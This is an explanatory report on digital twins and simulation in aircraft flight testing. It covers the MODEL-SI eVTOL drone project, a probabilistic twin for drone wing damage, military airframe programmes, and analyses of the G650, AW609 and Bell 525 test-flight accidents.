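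Each new version of the software could therefore fly safely without a flight record of its own. Engineers still had to fly it to find out how well it performed, and AFRL describes these flights as critical for checking the difference between simulator and aircraft. The safety argument depends on limits the Air Force already knew from decades of flying F-16s. A new aircraft type has no such record, and the purpose of envelope expansion is to find its limits, so its test team could not rely on ready-made trips in the same way.

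More recent tests have added checks on the software itself. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes missile-evasion flights using software that engineers had trained on billions of simulated missions and tried in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator. During the flights, new monitoring algorithms measured how closely the software's behaviour matched its behaviour in simulation, much as a twin's residuals measure the match between model and aircraft. In April 2026 the school tested stricter rules to stop such software from breaking limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. That month's tests also included intercepts of a live target using an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over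 eight flights.

None of these accounts explains how engineers decided which test points to repeat after each software change. The number of changed lines is not enough to decide this, because a large change may not affect the aircraft's behaviour and a small one may alter it completely.

### Has anyone measured the saving in flights?

None of the programmes described here has published a count of real test flights that a twin or an algorithm made unnecessary. The closest thing to a measurement is the fuel saving that Bostock and colleagues found in a simulator. Harp and colleagues suggest a sixfold saving, but they projected it from the record of one programme.

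DARPA's programme manager put the time saved by using the X-62A at a year or more. The saving came from having a reusable test aircraft, which let the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, and not from choosing test points better. The Nova 300 engineers said that comparing simulation with flight let them move faster from one flight to the next, but gave no figures. The Austrian company CycloTech announced in 2025 that simulations of its BlackBird demonstrator had accurately reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in flight. businessaviation.aero's *CycloTech Completes Summer Flight Test Campaign* repeats the claim but gives neither the size of the error nor the number of flights saved. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* likewise promises "substantial time and cost savings" from software that corrects the X-62A's controls in flight, but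 gives no figure.

A team could estimate the saving by replaying the complete records of a finished programme. An algorithm would choose the order of the test points, and the team would count how many the twin needed before it predicted the rest within tolerance. The replay could not show what would have happened at points that were never flown. The records would also have to include the data that engineers rejected, because much of the saving is supposed to come from those manoeuvres.

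## What have the twins built so far shown?

Researchers have built a twin of a small vertical take-off drone and another of a drone's wing, and the US Air Force has tried digital methods on full-size aircraft. The most detailed results come from the two drone projects. Both produced working models, but neither updated its model with data from real flights.

### MODEL-SI, a case study for the European regulator

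EASA wanted to find out whether a digital twin could help certify electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft, which rise on several propellers and then cruise on wings. Each propeller can turn at its own speed and any of them may fail, so testing every combination in flight is impractical, according to EASA's project leaflet, *MODEL-SI*. The agency hired the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) on a €700,000 contract that ran from December 2022 to August 2024.

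The original plan was to build a true twin. Engineers would build a fast aerodynamic model and update its parameters with data from detailed flow simulation (CFD), wind tunnels and flight tests. They would calculate an uncertainty interval for each prediction and consider the model validated if the CFD or test values fell inside. A model with very wide intervals would pass this check easily, so engineers would also have to require intervals narrow enough to be useful. ZHAW's project page, *Digital Transformation*, described a "living" twin that would follow a drone through its operating life.

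The team modelled the Skiron-X, a drone made by the Boeing subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences, instead of the Twingtec prototype listed as the test case on ZHAW's page. Aurora's Swiss branch joined in September 2023 and supplied the test flights, according to the company's *Aurora collaborates with Zurich University to bring eVTOL research to new heights* (2024). The drone weighs 22 kg, has a wingspan of about 5 metres and flies at up to 26 metres per second. Four propellers, two in front of the wing and two behind it, lift the drone, and a fifth at the tail pushes it forward in cruise.

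### A model made of replaceable modules

The team built the simulation in modules so that they could improve one without rewriting the others. The flight-mechanics module calculates how the whole drone moves and which control settings hold it in steady flight. The aeroelastic module calculates how the structure bends and vibrates under air loads, and would reveal flutter. Pedrioli, Vaiuso and colleagues explain in their conference paper, *Flight Simulation Model of a Multi-Fidelity Digital Twin of an eVTOL Drone*, that they could treat the two separately because the structure's vibrations and the drone's overall motion have well-separated frequencies.

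Each module started with a simple physical method. A grid of small vortices represented the wing and tail, a uniform disk represented each propeller, and connected beams represented the structure. These methods run quickly, but they ignore how the propellers, wing and tail affect one another. On the real drone, the wake of the front propellers passes over the wing and into the rear propellers, which then produce less thrust at the same rotation speed. The team therefore replaced the propeller model with a machine-learning model and kept conventional physics for the rest.

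The new propeller model takes eight inputs: the angle of attack, the sideslip angle, the airspeed and the speed of each of the five propellers. It returns ten outputs, the thrust and torque of each propeller. The researchers could train it on data from three kinds of simulation. According to Vaiuso's project slides, *Machine Learning models* (2024), one case takes a few seconds with the simplest method, a few hours with a method that tracks the vortices in the wake, and a week with CFD.

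The team ran about 2,000 cases with the faster method and about 60 with the vortex method, using the open-source program DUST. They had planned to use CFD as the reference, but EASA's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024), the closing presentation, reports that simulations with rotating propellers took too much computation to supply a database within a 20-month project. At a week per case, 60 cases run one after another would have taken about 14 months. The team had first tried to save time by replacing the propellers with disks in the CFD as well, but that approximation works only when the air flows nearly straight through the disk, and much of the air arrives from the side during an eVTOL's transition from hover to cruise.

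### How accurate was the propeller model?

The researchers compared two ways of combining the cheap and costly results: co-kriging, which uses Gaussian processes, and a Bayesian neural network with transfer learning. A Bayesian network has probability distributions in place of fixed internal weights, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different answers, and the spread of the answers indicates how uncertain the network is. The team also trained networks on each data set alone. The table gives the average errors from the conference paper and from the final presentation in November 2024:

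| Propeller model | Error in the conference paper | Error in the final presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Network, cheap simulations only | 8.5% | 4.88% |
| Network, vortex simulations only | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Co-kriging, both | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Bayesian network with transfer learning, both | 1.8% | 3.06% |

The Bayesian network had the lowest error both times, but its advantage over co-kriging fell from 69 per cent to 22 per cent. The second column is the better guide because its figures are averages over five rounds of testing, which depend less on which points are in the test set. Researchers normally hold out a different fifth of the data in each round. The two networks trained on a single source also swapped ranks, another sign that the first results depended heavily on the choice of test points.

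Co-kriging trained in about 4 minutes, compared with about 55 for the Bayesian network, and made each prediction roughly four times as fast. Because the network's gain was less than one percentage point, some engineers would reasonably choose co-kriging, the simpler method. Vaiuso reports that co-kriging performed poorly outside the range of the training data and where the response was strongly nonlinear, which is a better reason to use the network.

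The test errors were low, but when the researchers checked predictions by hand, they found that every model failed in some flow conditions. The propeller speeds in the vortex simulations tended to rise and fall together, so the networks had learned false associations between them. Flight data has the same weakness when an autopilot adjusts the elevator according to the angle of attack.

The team ran 52 more vortex simulations, using the network's uncertainty to choose the conditions. It also added 888 synthetic points, some by interpolating between existing results and others by changing the speed of one propeller at a time and adjusting its thrust along established curves. The final set had 1,004 points, 88 per cent of them synthetic, and the new model passed the team's checks.

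The synthetic points make the reported errors harder to interpret. The researchers reserved 15 per cent of the set, about 150 points, for testing. If they chose those at random, around 130 would be synthetic, and many would be interpolations between simulations used to train the network. A network can predict such points well and still be less accurate in a new flight condition. In *Regulation Guidance with AI*, the project's own advice on certification, Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues (2024) say that engineers must validate such a model on high-fidelity points not used in training.

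### Accurate compared with what?

The errors of 1.8 and 3.06 per cent measure the distance between the network and other simulations, mainly those from DUST. DUST has errors of its own, and the final presentation gives a sense of their size by comparing it with CFD of the complete drone:

| Simulation | Front propeller thrust (N) | Rear propeller thrust (N) | Wing vertical-force coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
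| DUST | 22.7 | 19.5 | 0.373 |
| Steady CFD, 115 million cells | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.267 |
| Time-varying CFD, 180 million cells | 24.9 | 17.8 | 0.282 |

Compared with the time-varying CFD, DUST gave 9 per cent less thrust at the front, 10 per cent more at the rear and 32 per cent more force on the wing. The two CFD runs differed by 11 per cent at the front and 24 per cent at the rear, so the uncertainty in the reference was several times larger than the network's error in copying it. ZHAW's project page describes the agreement between DUST and CFD as good, which is fair for early design but generous for a model meant to support certification.

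DUST also cannot represent separated flow, in which air breaks away from a surface, as in a stall. The project document *Lesson Learned* (Apicella, Coretti and colleagues, 2024) says that the method captures the wing's aerodynamics correctly only at low angles of attack. The final presentation suggests that using both CFD and a vortex method would have been safer, because their errors have different causes and each method could reveal the other's errors.

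The training data was also thinnest in the conditions that had motivated the project. The faster simulations covered every angle of attack and airspeeds up to 33 metres per second, partly to include gusts and failures. The vortex simulations concentrated on normal flight: hover, climb, descent, transition and cruise. In unusual cases such as a propeller failure, the network would rely mostly on the method that ignores interactions between the propellers and wing, or on synthetic points based on assumed thrust curves.

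### What the test flights checked

Aurora flew the Skiron-X drone in both hovering and winged flight, fitted with strain gauges and accelerometers. Pedrioli and colleagues then compared the simulation with the drone's pusher propeller speed, elevator angle and bending moment at the wing root, in straight, level flight and in steady turns with radii of 95, 150 and 330 metres. The simulation followed the trends but had consistent biases. They scaled the results against the drone's operating ranges, gave no percentage error, and describe the match as qualitative.

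The aerodynamic, thrust and structural models had not been adjusted to fit the flights, and the propeller network had been trained without flight data. This made the comparison a fair test of prediction, but it also meant that the twin had not been updated with data from the aircraft.

The clearest bias was that the simple aerodynamic model underestimated the drone's drag, so the simulated drone needed too little thrust and turned its pusher propeller too slowly. The new propeller network could not correct this because it did not change the drag model. It also hardly affected the elevator angle or the wing bending, so the flight comparison provides little evidence about whether the machine-learned part had improved the simulation.

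Estimating the missing drag from the flights would have been a natural first step towards a twin, but propeller speed alone would not have been enough. The simulated propeller turns too slowly if the model has either too little drag or too effective a propeller, which is another case of the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. Engineers could separate the two errors by measuring the propeller's thrust on the ground, or by gliding with the propeller off and timing the loss of height.

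The flight data wasn't good enough for much of this work. Apicella and colleagues say that calmer air, sensors for the angle of attack and sideslip, and manual control of the surfaces would have helped. Parameter estimation normally starts from doublets and other inputs that excite the drone's motion, which were hard to perform without manual control. Vibration from the propellers also added noise to the structural measurements.

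The most interesting physical result came from simulating the transition from hover to cruise. With the simple propeller model, the front and rear propellers turned at almost the same speed. With the network, the rear propellers had to turn faster to make up for the wake from the front propellers and wing, and the difference grew with airspeed. Engineers would expect this, but the conference paper compares two versions of the simulation here and does not include propeller speeds measured in a real transition. The network's uncertainty was also larger during the transition than before or after it.

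### Gusts adjusted to fit, and uncertainty that did not rise

The team used more real measurements for the structural module. They tuned it to match the natural frequencies from a ground vibration test, then calculated how strongly the wing bent and the drone shook in gusts. They compared these results with data from 14 flight points, some in hover and others in level turns. The conference paper presents the agreement as evidence that the model is valid and reliable.

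But nobody had measured the gusts in enough detail to feed them into the simulation. In broad terms, Pedrioli and colleagues adjusted the gust strength until the simulated bending and acceleration matched the flights. If a linear model bent only half as much as the real wing for a given gust, doubling the assumed gust would hide the error. The comparison still provides some evidence, because the team had to match bending and acceleration together, and a wrongly modelled wing would tend to spoil the ratio between them. But it provides very little evidence about the absolute size of the loads, which engineers need to decide how strong the wing must be.

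The analysis found no flutter or other instability. The final presentation lists effects that the team considered important for later models. One is that a propeller's wake takes time to build up when the propeller changes speed, a delay that was not negligible in the simulations. Helicopter research is little help here because helicopter rotors turn at nearly constant speed. Another effect is blade bending. According to the presentation, leaving it out could make the calculated loads too high or too low.

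The Bayesian network was meant to show high uncertainty where its predictions were poor. In the final presentation, the team reported that its stated uncertainty stayed stable even where errors were higher, and suggested that the model might be failing to express uncertainty on difficult points. This weakens the original validation rule, which depended on the uncertainty intervals. It also weakens the method the researchers used to choose their 52 extra simulations and proposed using in future to recommend test flights, because a search for high uncertainty will miss large errors where the network's stated uncertainty is low.

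The team calculated the 97.3 per cent "confidence" with its own formula, so the figure does not mean that 97.3 per cent of the correct values fell inside the network's band.

Apicella and colleagues report that the network also slowed the simulation so much that it could no longer run in real time. Each prediction took only about 0.02 seconds, but a flight simulation needs many in quick succession. The usual method for finding steady flight settings also requires the same input to give the same output every time. A Bayesian network's outputs vary, so the team had to change its approach.

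When the project ended, the team was not yet using flight data to update the model. ZHAW's *Case study training material* (2024) describes a twin that engineers keep refining as simulations and experiments supply new data, with no final version. Pedrazzini and colleagues recommend regular checks against measurements and a process for adding new data throughout the aircraft's life. These are proposals; the team built a modular simulation and compared it once with a set of flights. EASA's list of challenges from the project includes the need for greater reliability before certification use and the difficulty of providing learning assurance, the evidence that a machine-learned component was properly trained.

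Stakeholders had raised similar doubts, asking whether the model could predict beyond the tested flight conditions and whether a regulator could accept it with limited flight data (Righi and Pedrioli, 2024, *Report on the Stakeholder Workshops*). The project did not answer either question.

### A structural twin for a drone's wing

*A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) addresses two questions that MODEL-SI left open: how measurements should change the model, and how the model should then change the flight. In the example, a drone loses wing stiffness during a mission. The twin estimates the damage from strain gauges and sets how hard the drone may turn.

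They describe the drone and twin with six quantities, each of which can change at every time step:

| Quantity | In the drone example |
|---|---|
| Physical state | The wing's true condition, which nobody can observe completely |
| Observations | Strain-gauge readings |
| Digital state | The twin's estimates of stiffness, mass, damping and damage |
| Quantities of interest | Strains predicted by the structural model |
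| Control inputs | The choice between a gentler and a harder turn |
| Reward | A score for structural health, fast turning and accurate predictions |

The researchers connect these quantities in a graph, where each quantity is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The physical state affects the observations, the observations update the digital state, and the digital state determines the predictions. The predictions guide the control input, which affects the physical state at the next step. The main assumption is that, given the present state and control input, the next state does not depend on anything earlier.

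That assumption makes the update manageable. Writing D for the digital state, u for the control input and o for the observations, the current belief is

p(D_t | data so far) ∝ p(o_t | D_t) × Σ p(D_t | D_t−1, u_t−1) p(D_t−1 | earlier data)

The sum on the right predicts the present damage from the previous estimate and the last manoeuvre. The term before it measures how well each possible state fits the new readings. This follows the same predict-and-correct pattern as the Kalman filter but can handle damage that comes in separate levels.

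### Calibrating a real wing

Before simulating a mission, the researchers calibrated the twin to match a real drone wing with plywood ribs and a carbon-fibre skin. They removed the wings from the drone, mounted them upside down in a laboratory and did the calibration in three steps.

The researchers first measured the wing's length and its width at the root and tip. The manufacturer had allowed differences of up to 2.5 millimetres from the drawings, but the researchers' measurements were accurate to about 0.5 millimetres, so they treated the measured values as exact.

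Next, they hung weights of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 grams near the tip, twice each, and measured how far the wing bent. They started from an expert estimate that the stiffness of the carbon fibre was probably within 5 per cent of its nominal value. After the measurements, the best estimate was 0.73 per cent above nominal, with much less uncertainty. The wing in the model became about 0.6 per cent stiffer overall.

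Finally, they pulled the tip down by 10 millimetres, released it and recorded the vibration, repeating this five times. The real wing was 472 grams heavier than the model because the model left out an airspeed probe and the motors that move the control surfaces. The researchers divided the missing mass between these parts so that the model's first two bending frequencies matched the measurements as closely as possible. They then chose two damping coefficients to match the two measured damping ratios. An exact match was guaranteed with two unknowns and two measurements, so it doesn't test whether the damping model is right.

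This calibration used real data from a particular wing, so the resulting model better deserves to be called a "twin" than a generic design model does. The wing was not flown for the calibration, which was done only once. Kapteyn and colleagues propose using the procedure across a fleet, with shared structural models and a separate digital state for each drone.

### How the twin infers damage and limits the turns

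For the mission, the researchers defined two damage regions on the upper surface of the right wing. Each could have lost 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of its stiffness, giving 25 combinations. The twin calculated the strain that each combination should produce at 24 gauges and compared the results with noisy readings.

The simulated drone flew a series of level turns at either 2g or 3g, so its wing carried two or three times the drone's weight. At the same airspeed, a 3g turn has a radius about 39 per cent smaller than a 2g turn. In the twin, the assumed chance of each region losing another 20 percentage points of stiffness was 5 per cent in a 2g turn and 10 per cent in a 3g turn. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one such loss in a given region is 40 per cent at 2g and 65 per cent at 3g.

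A simplified, invented example shows how the estimate changes. Suppose the twin starts with a confident estimate that one region has lost 40 per cent of its stiffness. During a 3g turn the loss increases to 60 per cent, which raises the strain at four nearby gauges by 100 microstrain each (a microstrain is a stretch of one part in a million). The twin models gauge noise with a standard deviation of 125 microstrain, so no single reading is strong evidence of the change.

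If the four readings equal the values expected for the worse damage, they are exp(4 × 100² / (2 × 125²)) ≈ 3.6 times as likely under 60 per cent damage as under 40 per cent. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 3.6 raises the chance of the worse damage from 10 to 29 per cent. Two more 3g turns with the same readings raise it to 67 per cent and then 89 per cent. The twin therefore needs readings from a few turns before the worse damage becomes highly probable, and more accurate gauges reduce the number needed.

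Before the mission, the researchers weighed predicted strain against the benefit of faster turns and calculated a rule for flying the aircraft. It would make 3g turns until the first region had lost 60 per cent of its stiffness, then change to 2g. The second region did not affect the rule because in the model it had little influence on the wing's overall strength. In the simulation, the twin switched to gentler turns within two time steps of when the true loss reached 60 per cent.

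It estimated the first region accurately but remained much less certain about the second, because the gauge readings carried less information about it. That did little harm here, but the same gauge placement would have been a safety problem if the second region had been important to strength.

### What the drone simulation leaves untested

The mission, the damage and the strain readings were all simulated. Kapteyn and colleagues deliberately made the twin slightly wrong. The damage did not progress according to the twin's probabilities, and the gauges had noise of 150 microstrain instead of the 125 assumed in the twin. The twin still worked, which shows that the updating method can tolerate an imperfect damage forecast and a modest error in the assumed noise.

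But the researchers generated the "true" strains with the twin's own structural model, so the test included no physics missing from the model, and the right answer was always among the 25 damage combinations the twin considered. On a real wing, a crack might start somewhere else, a gauge might come loose, or the calculated air loads might be wrong. The twin would still choose the combination that fitted best, so a loose gauge could make it report damage that did not exist, and damage outside the two regions could go unrecognised.

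The twin has one check on its best estimate, which is to compare the measured strains with the strains that estimate predicts. Large differences would suggest that none of the 25 explanations was adequate. The researchers include this error in the reward but do not test the check on an unexpected kind of damage. They list model discrepancy, sensor placement and the amount of computing that detailed models need as open problems.

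A real test could start on the ground. Engineers could remove material from a spare wing without telling the people running the twin where, apply loads, and check whether the twin's estimates were right. They could then fly with harmless, reversible changes, such as an added mass at the wingtip, before trusting the twin to respond to actual damage.

### Full-size military aircraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Airframe Digital Twin programme applied a similar idea to metal fatigue in fighters. Air forces have usually planned inspections from a fatigue model of the whole fleet, adjusted for how hard each aircraft has flown. The programme aimed to give each airframe its own probabilistic model of crack growth and update it with usage records and inspection results. Engineers tried the approach on a full-size F-15 outer wing in a laboratory.

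An inspection can change such a model even when it finds nothing. Suppose the model gives a 20 per cent chance that a long crack has formed at a bolt hole, and inspectors find 90 per cent of such cracks and never mistake sound metal for one. If they find no crack, the chance falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent, and the airframe might then fly for longer before its next inspection. If the inspectors could find only half of such cracks, the chance would fall to about 11 per cent.

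A full-size wing is a much harder test than a model drone's wing, because it has many fastener holes and load paths where cracks can develop. Predicting crack growth is still easier on a laboratory rig than in flight, because engineers set the loads themselves. On an operational fighter, they have to work out the loads at each point from a limited number of sensors, and any error affects the predicted crack growth.

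The T-7A, a jet trainer that Boeing and Saab developed for the US Air Force, is the best-known full-size aircraft designed with digital models. It first flew in December 2016, about three years after design work began, and the Air Force selected it in 2018. Boeing credited the digital approach with an 80 per cent cut in assembly hours and a 75 per cent improvement in first-time quality. Those benefits came from making parts that fitted together, and they do not show how well the models predicted flight.

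In flight, the aircraft showed wing rock, a repeated rolling from side to side, at high angles of attack, and engineers changed the flight-control software to deal with it. These conditions are among the hardest to predict because the airflow over the wing separates and becomes unsteady. The escape system also had problems in ground tests, and in 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised concerns about it and about the schedule. Digital design had shortened the time to first flight, but testing was still needed to find these problems.

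### Which of them updated itself from flight data?

None of the projects demonstrated a model that repeatedly corrected itself with measurements from a real aircraft in flight. They differ in how close they came:

| Project | Real measurements used to adjust the model | Updates from real flight data |
|---|---|---|
| MODEL-SI | Ground vibration test; engineers also adjusted the assumed gusts to match flights | None to the propeller or aerodynamic models |
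| Drone wing twin | Size, bending and vibration of a wing in the laboratory | None; the updates at every turn used simulated readings |
| Airframe Digital Twin | Laboratory test of an F-15 wing | None in the laboratory test |
| T-7A | Engineers revised the control software after test flights | No automatic updating demonstrated |

The T-7A has flown the most, but its digital models were mainly used to design and manufacture the whole type, so they were not a twin of one airframe. Kapteyn and colleagues had the most complete updating method, which ran once per simulated turn. MODEL-SI flew a real drone and had a flexible model, so it could have come closest to combining real flights with model updating. Its engineers compared the simulation with the flights and found that the simulated drag was too low, but they finished the project without correcting the model.

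## What happened when a model was wrong about a test flight?

The MODEL-SI simulation underestimated a drone's drag, and nobody was hurt. Crews died in three other test programmes where engineers relied on models with more dangerous errors. The aircraft were the Gulfstream G650 business jet in 2011, the AgustaWestland AW609 tiltrotor in 2015 and the Bell 525 helicopter in 2016. Detailed official reports on all three accidents include what earlier flights had shown.

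These cases are included because the models failed, so they do not measure how often models fail. Many test points go as predicted and never lead to an accident report. The three reports can still show whether the data that could have corrected the model already existed. None of them describes a continuously updated twin, so we can only infer what one would have changed.

### Gulfstream G650: a stall two degrees early

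On 2 April 2011 a G650 crashed on take-off at Roswell, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight-test engineers. The crew was testing a take-off in which one engine fails. At 105 knots the copilot pulled the right engine back to idle, and the pilot continued the take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), traces the crash to wrong values for the angle at which the wing would stall and the speed the crew was trying to reach.

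Close to the runway, the ground changes the airflow around an aircraft. In this "ground effect", the wing produces more lift at a given angle of attack but stalls at a lower one. Gulfstream predicted that the G650 would stall at 14.7° in free air and that the ground would reduce this by 1.6°, to 13.1°. A device would shake the pilot's control column at 12.3° to warn of a stall. In the accident, the outer part of the right wing stalled at about 11.2°, just as the aircraft left the ground. The aircraft rolled to the right, and the column first shook 1.7 seconds after the stall began. Half a second later, the wingtip hit the runway.

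Gulfstream had first used a reduction of 2°, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011 the engineer leading the take-off tests changed it to 1.6° after analysing flight data. He apparently assumed that the wing could produce the same maximum lift near the ground as in free air, a point on which the technical literature was divided. Gulfstream's flow simulations after the accident showed that the maximum was lower near the ground and that the true reduction was about 3°. The update therefore made the model less accurate, because the engineer had interpreted the flight data using a wrong assumption.

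That month Gulfstream also raised the warning threshold from 11.6° to 12.3°, because the control column's shaking kept spoiling tests. Even the old setting would have been too high to warn of a stall at 11.2°.

The wing had stalled early twice before:

| Flight | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle | What happened | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° | Rolled 8° to the right | The pilot raised the nose too far |
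| 132, March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° | Rolled 8° to the right | A sideways disturbance, made worse because the yaw damper was off |
| 153, April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° | Wingtip struck the runway | – |

The pilots of flight 132 thought, while still in the cockpit, that the aircraft had stalled, and the lead engineer worried that it had. But the angle of attack had reached only 11.5°, and he believed the model's incorrect prediction that the wing would not stall below 13°. He and a senior test pilot therefore ruled out a stall and blamed the disturbance instead.

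After the accident, Gulfstream's engineers calculated residuals, the differences between the forces and moments predicted by a simulator and those derived from the aircraft's recorded motion. The residuals included a large rolling moment to the right that began at 11.2°. The same analysis identified the earlier stalls on flights 88 and 132. The NTSB concluded that the flight data collected before the accident were enough to work out the true reduction in stall angle.

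The second wrong number was the take-off safety speed, which the aircraft should reach by a height of 35 feet with one engine out. Gulfstream had promised a take-off distance of 6,000 feet, and a low safety speed helps keep the distance short, so the company chose the lowest speed the rules allowed, 1.13 times the stall speed. It then worked backwards to the speeds for raising the nose and lifting off, using differences taken from an older aircraft, the G550. Nobody used a simulation to check whether the G650 could take off as planned at these speeds.

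On the day of the accident, the crew completed 11 take-offs before the fatal one. Each time, the aircraft was 4 to 12 knots too fast at 35 feet, against a tolerance of 2 knots. If the errors had been random, with fast and slow equally likely, 11 fast results in a row would happen about once in 2,000 attempts. The team treated the excess speed as a problem of piloting technique and raised the nose earlier and earlier. On the twelfth take-off, the pilot raised the nose past the 9° target without pausing.

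Gulfstream later raised the safety speed for those conditions from 135 to 150 knots. It now calculates take-off speeds with a simulation that includes ground effect, and the stall warning adjusts for height above the ground. Engineers at the test site also run two simulations in real time. If the aircraft handles abnormally, accelerates less than predicted or takes too long to climb, they stop testing until they can explain the difference. The G650 received its FAA certificate in September 2012.

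### AW609: an oscillation that had always died away

The AW609, like the V-22 Osprey, is a tiltrotor with a rotor at each wingtip. On 30 October 2015, the second prototype broke up in a dive over northern Italy, killing both pilots. The report by ANSV, Italy's air-safety investigation agency, *Accident occurred to the AgustaWestland AW609 aircraft registration marks N609AG*, describes an oscillation in roll and yaw that grew until the rotors struck the wings.

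The manufacturer had modified this prototype's tail in 2013, fitting a smaller fin and a tapered rear fuselage to reduce drag. The wind-tunnel tests from 1997 used the original shape. For the new shape, engineers relied on CFD, other simulations and a series of test flights. They found no difference in behaviour between the two tails within the permitted range of sideslip, the sideways angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air.

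With the new tail, the prototype had previously flown at up to 285 knots. The plan for the accident flight was to dive at 293 knots, the highest speed in the design, and then apply a small vibration through the rotors. This would have been an increase of eight knots, but the first dive reached 303 knots and the second 295. Dynamic pressure is about 13 per cent higher at 303 knots than at 285.

In the third dive, a slight roll oscillation appeared four seconds into the recording, followed by one in yaw a second later. The crew did not react at first. At 21 seconds the pilot remarked on the roll and yaw, and at 23 seconds he began to move the controls against the roll. An amber message then warned that the system was using up much of the available yaw control. The right rotor hit the wing at 33 seconds. By then the sideslip had reached 10.5°, well over the 4° limit at that speed, and the rotor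 blades were flapping far outside their normal path. The impacts damaged fuel and hydraulic lines along the front of the wings.

Moving the AW609's wing surfaces to roll the aircraft also pushes air sideways against the fin, so the flight-control software added a yaw command to every roll command to compensate. The pilot responded normally and correctly opposed the roll, but the added yaw commands were in step with the yaw oscillation and amplified it.

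Head (2016), in *AW609 flight control laws may have contributed to fatal accident*, reports that test crews had seen milder oscillations on earlier flights of both prototypes. The manufacturer had judged them slight and self-damping, meaning they died away without any action by the pilot. ANSV thinks the crew probably knew this, which may explain why they left the oscillation alone for nearly 20 seconds.

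In an earlier incident in July 2014, the right wing stalled during a tight turn that exceeded the planned load limit. The aircraft sideslipped and the right rotor lightly struck the wing. The manufacturer responded by restricting the flight envelope and adding the amber message that later appeared in the fatal dive.

After the accident, investigators tried to reproduce the oscillation on the manufacturer's engineering simulator, using the same software and flight conditions, but could not. They produced one only after adding algorithms that made the simulated aerodynamics very different from the real aircraft's, and even then the timing of the motion was different. According to ANSV, the likely reason was the lack of wind-tunnel and flight data on the new tail at such speeds. Engineers also used this simulator to design the control software and reduce risk before flights.

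The agency recommended that regulators make sure the aircraft's high-speed aerodynamics and control software were reviewed. The manufacturer planned to run an extensive new series of wind-tunnel tests and revise the control software.

### Bell 525: a vibration sustained through the controls

On 6 July 2016 a Bell 525 prototype broke up near Italy, Texas, killing both pilots. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a vibration of about six cycles per second grew so severe that the crew could not keep the rotor turning fast enough.

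The crew was simulating the loss of one engine at 185 knots, the helicopter's speed limit at the time. Software cut the engines' combined power to what one could supply, and the rotor slowed from 100 to about 91 per cent of normal speed. To let it recover, the pilot had to lower the collective, the lever that changes the angle of all the blades together. In the two comparable tests the NTSB describes, the crew had lowered it to 51 and 43 per cent of its travel. This time they stopped at 58 per cent, and the rotor settled at about 92 per cent of normal speed.

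Within two seconds, the helicopter began to shake. The blades were swinging within the plane of the rotor, with neighbouring blades moving together and apart like scissors. This "scissors mode" shook the fuselage at 6.8 Hz at full rotor speed and at 6.2 Hz at 92 per cent. Two feedback loops sustained the vibration. The shaking moved the pilot's arm and with it the collective lever, which shook the rotor harder. The motion sensors that normally help the helicopter resist gusts also picked up the shaking, and the flight computer responded with commands that shook the rotor at the same frequency.

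The effect of the first loop can be written in a simplified form. On average, the collective moved 0.2 inches for every g of vibration at the seat. If each inch of lever movement produces G units of g at the seat, and the two are exactly in step, then

total vibration = original vibration / (1 − 0.2 G)

With G = 2.5, feedback doubles the vibration, and with G = 5 or more, the vibration grows until something else limits it. The real system was more complicated, and investigators could not separate the contributions of the pilot's arm and the sensors. But the formula shows how a vibration that would normally fade can persist when a person holds the lever.

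Bell's model of how the structure, air loads and controls interact left out the scissors mode and the feedback through the collective. Engineers had put pilots on a shaking table to measure how sideways vibration affected the cyclic, the other hand control, but had not tested how vertical vibration affected the collective. The control software had a filter for the cyclic but not for the collective.

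Two earlier flights had excited the scissors mode, both at 145 to 152 knots in banked turns that loaded the blades heavily, with the rotor at full speed. The vibration died away quickly as the load eased, consistent with Bell's experience that the mode was well damped at full rotor speed. On the accident flight, the blades were again heavily loaded, but the slower rotor lowered the vibration frequency and allowed the feedback to develop.

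Bell had not tested sustained flight below full rotor speed with one engine out, because its engineers expected the rotor to pass through that range briefly. In earlier tests that day, rotor speed had fallen to about 90 per cent and recovered, but the time it took to return to its target had grown from 3.4 seconds at 102 knots to 13 seconds at 175 knots. The next test, at 185 knots, was only slightly faster, but it went much further beyond tested conditions because the crew stayed at a rotor speed that nobody had tested for more than a moment under those conditions.

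After the accident, Bell added a filter to the collective control and changed the sensor filters. It ran the missing shake-table tests, corrected its model with data from test flights and the accident, and planned tests with one engine out at 95 to 100 per cent rotor speed. In 2026, ten years after the accident, Aviation Week's *Bell Says FAA Commences 525 System Integration Lab Trials* described the FAA's laboratory trials as one of the last steps to a type certificate.

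### What could a continuously updated twin have caught?

In all three programmes, some earlier flight had produced a measurement that the model could not explain. The evidence differed in strength, and so does the case that a twin would have prevented the accident. The last two rows of the table are inference:

| | G650 | AW609 | Bell 525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence | Two stalls below the predicted angle, and take-off speeds that were always too high | Milder oscillations that died away | The same vibration in two turns, at full rotor speed |
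| What a twin might have flagged | A sudden rolling moment and a steady speed error | Roll and yaw motion missing from the simulator | A vibration missing from the model |
| Chance of preventing the accident | Good, if the team acted on the alarm | Uncertain | Low from updating alone |

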